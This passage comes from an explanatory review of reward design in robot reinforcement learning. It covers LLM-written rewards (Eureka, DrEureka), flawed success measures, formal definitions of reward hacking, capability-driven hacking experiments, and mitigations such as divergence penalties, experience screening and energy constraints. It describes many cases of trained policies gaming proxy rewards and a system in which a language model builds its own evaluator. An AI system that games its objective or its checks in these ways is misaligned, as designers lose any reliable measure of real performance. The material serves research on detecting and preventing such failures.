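| GPT-4 | Random choices within the bounds | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, without the bounds | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
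| GPT-4 | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

With the human-written ranges, policies trained on GPT-4's reward were barely faster than those trained on the human-written reward, so most of the improvement came from the ranges. Without the bounds, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. The team takes this failure as evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the published human ranges.

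The average of the 16 gives a fairer comparison than the best, because the team could identify the best only by testing them all on the robot. On average, the policies trained with GPT-4's designs ran 26 percent faster than the one trained with the human design. But the human-designed policy had learned to run at many speeds, which is a harder task than running at 2 metres per second, the only speed GPT-4's policies were trained for.

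In a second test, a real robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. The best policy trained with GPT-4's reward and ranges turned it 9.39 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human design. GPT-4's policies averaged 4.67 radians and dropped the cube after 16 seconds on average, whereas the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. The human-written reward stopped increasing at 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds, while GPT-4's kept increasing beyond that speed, so the human-written reward encouraged fast rotation less.

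The team also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward to copy. In the laboratory, it stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds while a person held a horizontal leash to keep it within a safe area. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it once operated for more than four minutes. The simulator treated the ball as rigid, so the team told GPT-4 that the real ball was soft and bouncy and asked it to allow for this in its ranges.

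### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Later systems have kept much of Eureka's approach. *MLREF* (2026) opens its instructions to the language model with the same sentence as Eureka's. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) borrows from Eureka's instructions but makes GPT-4 keep the shaping terms separate from the reward for solving the task. The paper suggests positive shaping terms when an episode can end before the robot reaches its goal. This reduces the robot's incentive to crash early but can encourage it to linger.

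Other papers check the generated code, or base it on terrain data or published code. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) tests whether each reward runs and returns output of the right shape and type, and sends any failures back for repair. These tests catch broken programs but would miss the backwards rotation penalty. *E-SDS* (2025) gives the language model statistics about the terrain around a humanoid, so that its rewards can use the robot's sensors. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), the program selects and tunes reward terms from published code for a four-legged robot, rather than inventing new ones.

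*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) limits the language model's role further. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time. A rule might require the torso always to stay above some height h, for example. The system sets h from recordings of expert motion and discards any rule that the recordings consistently break. The reward depends on the margin by which the robot satisfies the remaining rules. If h is 25 centimetres and the torso never drops below 28, the margin is 3 centimetres. The recordings provide a check that does not depend on the language model's judgement, much as the pilot's flights did for the Stanford helicopter. The team has tested the method only in simulation, so DrEureka's trials are better evidence about real robots.

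Training time and compute remain limitations, because every candidate reward needs its own training run. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids these runs by having a language model revise a robot's control program after each trial, without reinforcement learning. This is much faster, but according to the paper, peak performance is likely to be lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

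*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version of Eureka's search that uses GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model. This version trains only four candidates, in two rounds of two. The larger change is that Astra also builds the program that evaluates the policies and decides which candidate to develop. In the original Eureka, people wrote the success measure in advance. An error in Astra's interpretation of the task could now affect both the reward and the test.

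### Errors in the success measure

Human-written measures of success can be wrong too. In one of Eureka's tasks, two hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but an attempt counts as successful if the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket. A policy that held a full kettle beside the bucket would meet this criterion. Starting from the human-written reward, Eureka raised the success rate on this task from 11 to 91 percent, but that increase alone does not show that any water reached the bucket.

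Two other tasks are both described as having the hands close an open door, but success requires a door-handle distance of less than 0.5 in one and more than 0.5 in the other. Unless this is a misprint, at least one measure contradicts its description. Eureka would favor rewards that score well on the measure, since GPT-4's reading of the description affects only which rewards it proposes.

*PhySA* (2026) reran Eureka on a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk, and the resulting policy scored well without walking. In 150 test episodes, the humanoid moved its legs on the spot and ended less than 3 millimetres from where it began. The score gave it 5 points for every time step it stayed upright, minus a small penalty for its commands. At an earlier stage of training, this policy averaged 879 points over 186 time steps. A competing policy that moved forward collected only 322, because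 its episodes lasted 74 time steps.

This is good evidence that a bonus for staying upright can hide a failure to walk, but it does not show that the original experiment's measure was flawed. That measure was the humanoid's forward progress, so this policy would have scored near zero. The competing method's developers ran the comparison, and their search settings may have affected Eureka's performance.

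One reply is that a person watching the robot would notice such failures. A video of the humanoid, for example, would show that it was not going anywhere. Ma and colleagues tested a form of human review by replacing the automatic training statistics with plain-language comments on how a humanoid ran. They then showed 20 students videos of the resulting policy and of the best one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran slightly slower and so would have scored lower on the success measure, which counted only speed.

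The study supports using human review to catch visible faults such as an unstable gait. Video would not reliably reveal high motor torques or rapidly alternating commands, as with the drone loops that people judged by eye. Review also takes time. It was manageable in the experiment with human comments, which produced only one reward per round, but nobody could watch hundreds of policies for every task. If a person reviews only the highest-scoring policy, the search may already have discarded a better one.

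Reviewing the success measure before the search begins takes much less time. The kettle's measure is a single line of code, and a reader can see that it has no term for the water.

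## Controlled experiments on when rewards are gamed

The kettle task lacked a measure of its real goal. In controlled experiments, researchers define two rewards in advance, a proxy for training the policy and a true reward that measures the real goal. The policy never receives the true reward, which researchers use to evaluate it. They can then measure when a higher proxy score stops meaning better performance, and compare remedies.

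### Two policies ranked in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a pair of rewards as hackable if the rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. If J is a policy's expected return, there must be policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The two hovering flights described earlier are an example. Suppose a designer wants the smooth hover, which a penalty weight of 2 on abrupt commands favours, but trains with a weight of 0.5. Replacing the smooth flight with the jerky one raises the proxy return from 257 to 315 and lowers the true return from 255 to 177.

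Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2), so the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another set, because the unrewarded kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room.

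The proxy and true rewards conflict again once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, although the second earns twice the true reward.

The main theorem shows that this is unavoidable. If the policies under consideration include all the small variations on some randomised policy, two rewards will conflict unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

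The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so if policies are plotted by these frequencies, those with equal return lie along straight contour lines. Where the contours of the proxy and the true reward cross, a small step in some direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a step is impossible only if the contours are parallel and both returns increase in the same direction, in which case the two rewards rank every policy alike.

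The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It still holds if only policies close to the proxy's optimum are considered, or only policies that rarely act at random. It does not hold for a finite set of policies. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, some useful proxy differs from the true reward without ever conflicting with it. The theorem does not strictly cover a drone, because its position and speed vary continuously, but it is hard to see why that would make conflicts rarer.

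A reward that is only rescaled or given potential-based shaping passes the test, because neither change affects how it ranks policies. Almost every other reward in the earlier cases fails, including the one used to train Swift, which beat champion pilots even though its reward had no term for the opponent. The definition counts a conflict between any two policies, even ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their result means that a designer cannot make a proxy safe just by choosing its formula carefully, but it does not predict how often a learner will exploit one.

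### What happens as learners become more capable

Pan and colleagues investigated this experimentally in 2022. They wrote proxies by hand for several simulated environments, and according to Skalse and colleagues, training on the proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later reused three of the environments:

| Environment | Proxy | True objective |
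|---|---|---|
| Traffic that includes a few self-driving cars | average speed | short total commute time |
| Lockdown rules during a pandemic | leaves out the political cost of some decisions | includes that cost |
| Insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes | gives priority to a low insulin bill | the patient's health |

In the traffic simulator, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to a highway, which can raise the average speed of all cars. In a made-up example, 20 cars drive on the highway at 25 metres per second while 5 are held at a standstill on the ramp, so the average speed is 20. If the 5 cars join the highway, all 25 slow to 15. Blocking the ramp therefore gives a higher average speed, but the 5 cars on it never arrive, which makes the total commute time very large.

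Pan and colleagues varied a learner's capability by changing the size of its network, how finely it could choose its actions, how much noise its observations contained, and how long it trained. More capable learners often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the true reward dropped abruptly when capability passed a threshold and the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. The traffic example suggests how this could happen. A car that only slows down near the ramp holds everybody up, so blocking may earn more proxy reward only once a policy can block the ramp completely.

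These drops limit what a designer can learn from a weaker policy. The true reward may rise along with the proxy for a small network but collapse for a larger one trained on the same proxy. Pan and colleagues proposed building detectors for abnormal policies and offered several simple ones as a starting point.

Skalse and colleagues also cite a case in which an improved learner surprised researchers by making a simulated two-legged cheetah, meant to run, cartwheel in a way that scored so highly it broke the simulator. Pan and colleagues' results are good evidence that greater capability can expose a bad proxy, though 4 of their 9 settings produced no hacking.

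### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Nearly every proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, so that definition does not separate sensible proxies from careless ones. Laidlaw and colleagues start with how designers choose a proxy. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a quantity that correlates with success in it. When people drive normally, for example, a higher average speed means shorter commutes.

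In this definition, the base policy is the source of this ordinary behaviour. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward (r > 0) over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses nearly the same definition for its proofs and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

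Whether a behavior counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy it is compared with. An arm that flips a brick instead of stacking it earns no true reward for stacking, but neither does an arm that moves at random. The flip therefore does not count as hacking if the base policy is random movement, but it does if the base policy is that of a person who can stack bricks by remote control.

The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the new policy close to the base policy, where the proxy is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

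true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward the base policy collects. D is the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If the new policy concentrates on a fifth of the base policy's behaviour, doing everything in that fifth 5 times as often, D is 4. The square root is then 1.2, and the true reward must rise by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If the policy concentrates on a tenth of that behaviour, D is 9, the square root is 1.8, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

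During training, the method subtracts a penalty proportional to √D from the proxy return. A simpler penalty, common in training language models, compares only the actions that the two policies choose in the same situation, so it can miss gradual changes. A drone that leans half a degree further than usual at every step has barely changed its commands but ends up somewhere else. The table gives the true reward under each method, using the chi-squared form of both penalties. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

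| Trained on | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on states and actions prevented hacking in all three environments. It achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 11 percent in the pandemic simulator. These figures are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength, which was selected using the true reward. A designer would not normally have the true reward. The theorem recommends a strength, but calculating it requires r, which also depends on the true reward.

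A base policy is hard to find for aerobatics. A conventional hovering controller never turns upside down, so a flip would make D infinite and the theorem would be uninformative about it. The Stanford group could keep its helicopter close to good behaviour because a pilot had already flown the manoeuvres.

### Screening experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid this restriction. Their learner keeps a memory of past steps, each with its state, command, reward and next state, and trains on samples from it. The method decides which new steps may enter the memory:

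1. A reward model, first trained on experience free of hacking, predicts the reward for each new step. If the prediction is close to the reward received, the step enters the memory.
2. If not, the program makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without it.
3. It simulates both copies and scores them with the learner's current reward model and value estimates, which it holds fixed during the comparison.
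4. If the copy that trained on the new step scores lower, the program discards the step and starts a new episode.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target that moved to a new place in each 50-step episode. The normal reward was a penalty for distance from the target and for effort, so it was never positive. The researchers added a hidden "button", a small region that gave 50 points once the arm's tip had stayed there for 15 steps in a row. An ordinary learner consistently found the button when a target appeared inside the region, and in later episodes it held the button instead of reaching for targets. The reward model had learned from random movements that almost never triggered the button, so it gave a low score to a copy that stayed there, far from the target, and the program rejected those steps.

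The other main robotics test used HalfCheetah, the simulated runner that had learned to cartwheel. It normally earns reward for speed, minus a penalty for effort. The researchers added a bonus to imitate an optical sensor that overestimates speed when the sensor is too close to the ground. If the runner's front tip drops below a certain height while its speed is above 6, it earns an extra point for every millimetre the tip is below zero. If the heights are in metres, the bonus starts at 230 points a step, compared with about 6 for running at that speed on the task's usual scale.

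In both tests, the screened learner's average performance over 10 runs was about the same as that of a learner trained on the true reward. Its mean on HalfCheetah was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that the screened learner sometimes rejected legitimate experience, or lost practice when the program restarted an episode. Screening increased training time from 75 to 135 minutes for the arm and from 65 to 272 minutes for HalfCheetah.

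Comparing copies can be worth the extra work. In a grid world where the learner had to move a box, the researchers tried a cruder filter that discarded every step with a surprising reward. This also removed useful experience, and the learner never reached the best policy. With the full method, the learner accepted a surprising bonus that did not interfere with moving the box.

The robot results are weaker evidence that the screening itself helps. When the researchers froze the reward model after its early training and let the learner use it without screening, the learner performed as well as one trained on the true reward on the arm, HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot. The frozen model could not reward the bonus because it had not been trained on it. Screening clearly helped in one grid world, where the frozen model was wrong and true performance collapsed without screening.

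Opryshko and colleagues also tested whether Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty could work in their four grid worlds. They took a safe but limited policy as the base, then looked for any penalty strength at which an ideal policy would rank above both the base policy and a hacking one. In one world, no such strength existed in any of 10 runs. In the others, the share of runs with a suitable strength varied from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the world and how they made the policies random. They did not train policies with the penalty, so these results don't show how well it performs in training.

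The new method does not help if the early experience already includes the flawed reward, because the reward model learns that reward too. Opryshko and colleagues say that the method would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from gaming its reward, because the game rewarded hitting targets from the start. The same would be true of the bicycle's reward for approaching its goal.

### A limit in place of a penalty weight

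The jet engineers raised and lowered penalty weights by hand until the aircraft flew acceptably. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on some cost, such as energy, and the training program finds the weight. The aim is to maximise the expected return J_R while keeping the expected cost J_C at or below a limit b. The most common method trains the policy to maximise

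J_R − λ × (J_C − b)

and adjusts the multiplier λ after each round:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + β × (J_C − b)

where β is a small step size. If the policy exceeds the limit, the penalty grows. If it stays below the limit, the penalty shrinks, and it can fall to zero.

*ECO*, the study of a walking humanoid mentioned earlier, set a limit of 60 joules for 24 seconds of walking at 0.1 metres per second. The multiplier started at 0 with a step size of 0.001. Suppose the first policy uses 100 joules. The update is

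new λ = 0 + 0.001 × (100 − 60) = 0.04

so each joule now has a penalty of 0.04 points. A livelier gait that earns 2 extra points for 30 extra joules is still worth it, by 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 points. If the next policy uses 90 joules, λ rises to 0.07, and the same gait now loses 0.1 points overall. If the policy then drops to 50 joules, λ falls to 0.06. (*ECO* prints the update with a minus sign, which would reduce the penalty on a policy that uses too much energy, but the objective it gives implies a plus. It also uses an optimiser to scale the steps, so its actual values would differ.)

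The same team also trained policies with fixed energy penalties, weighted from 0.001 to 0.1. The small weights did not save enough energy, and the large ones made the robot unstable and prone to falling. With the adjusted multiplier, the robot reached the 60-joule limit without falling, averaged over 10 runs. Starting the multiplier at zero may have helped, because it gave the robot some time to learn to walk before energy use was heavily penalized.

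The team then ran the policy on BRUCE, a real 70-centimetre, 4.8-kilogram humanoid. They report that it used about 2.3 times less energy than a policy trained with ordinary PPO, and about 6 times less than a conventional planning controller. The comparison with PPO is better evidence of the constraint's effect, because the planning controller differs in almost every other way.

The team still had to tune the limit. They lowered it in steps until they found a suitable value, which took about 4 hours per search, and raised it to 70 and 80 joules for faster walking. Adding more constraints made training less stable, so they kept only two, one on energy and one on the symmetry of the gait. But a limit in joules is easier to reason about than a weight in points, whose effect depends on every other term in the reward. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*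 (2025) also notes that constraints can reduce the work of designing rewards, and cites their use on two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots.

The energy limit is also a proxy. *ECO* calculates energy by multiplying each joint's torque by its speed and ignoring the sign. A motor holding a bent knee in place has zero speed, so its calculated energy is zero, although the current through its windings produces heat. A policy could therefore stay within the limit and still warm its motors, much as the drones with rapidly alternating commands did.

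### Failures that nobody has named

A constraint restricts only what someone has thought to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that constrained reinforcement learning can prevent misbehaviour, but object that it "simply shifts the difficulty" from writing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. In Osei's grid world, a cleaning robot learned to hide dirt under a rug, which shows how much a designer may need to know to choose those constraints.

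Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random floor plans, one that covered dirt and one that carried it to the bin. They scored 24.0 and 23.9 on the sensor, but the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 of the 4 patches on average. Osei then penalised each covered patch and any dirt the robot was still carrying when time ran out.

Osei describes the remedy as constrained reinforcement learning, but the multiplier stayed at 2 throughout, so it was an ordinary fixed penalty. In this grid world, the robot can remove a patch of dirt from the sensor's view in only three ways: by covering it, delivering it, or picking it up and never delivering it. Over a whole episode, therefore,

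gain in sensor score = patches delivered + cost

For the robot trained with the penalty, this was 3 = 2 + 1. It never used the rug, so the cost of 1 means it was still holding a patch at the end, even though the paper says it abandoned none.

Rearranged, the equation shows that the sensor gain minus the penalty equals the number of patches delivered, so a designer who could write this penalty could also have written the true reward. The penalty worked because it covered every way the robot could cheat. If the robot could also push dirt through the doorway, the sensor score would rise while the penalty stayed at zero, and the equation would no longer hold.

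A multiplier limits a cost only on average, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. Osei also proposes a hard constraint, which would end the episode or block the offending action after K violations. The equation then guarantees that the number of patches delivered is at least the sensor gain minus K in every episode. A robot that never moves also meets this guarantee, because its sensor gain is zero. Osei has not yet trained a robot this way.

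A limit on a resource covers more than a ban on particular tricks. *ECO* did not have to list wasteful gaits, because any gait that uses too much energy by its formula exceeds the limit, including unforeseen ones. But the limit would not stop the humanoid from sliding on its hips if that used little energy.

### From small environments to real machines

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues holds regardless of the environment's size, so it applies to robotics as well. The experiments carry over less directly. Grid worlds have a few discrete actions, and their designers often build in one known loophole. In the traffic and glucose control experiments, a program can calculate the true reward from a formula at every step, whereas a robotics team has to estimate true performance from tests that may be faulty, as Bora's were.

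The capability results probably apply to robots that train in simulation, where exploration with a larger network or a longer run can expose loopholes as freely as it can in a traffic simulator. If performance drops suddenly on a real robot, the cause could be the reward, the simulator or both, and a single measurement would not be enough to determine which.

The remedies also face practical obstacles. The method of Opryshko and colleagues simulates two possible futures whenever a reward is surprising, and their robotics tests ran these simulations in the exact simulator. A real robot would need an accurate model of itself. The method also restarts the episode after a rejection, which a drone in mid-air cannot do, although a backup controller could take over. Of the remedies described here, only *ECO*'s energy limit was tested on a real robot. That trial showed a constraint can save energy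 on hardware, but it did not include a loophole for the policy to exploit.
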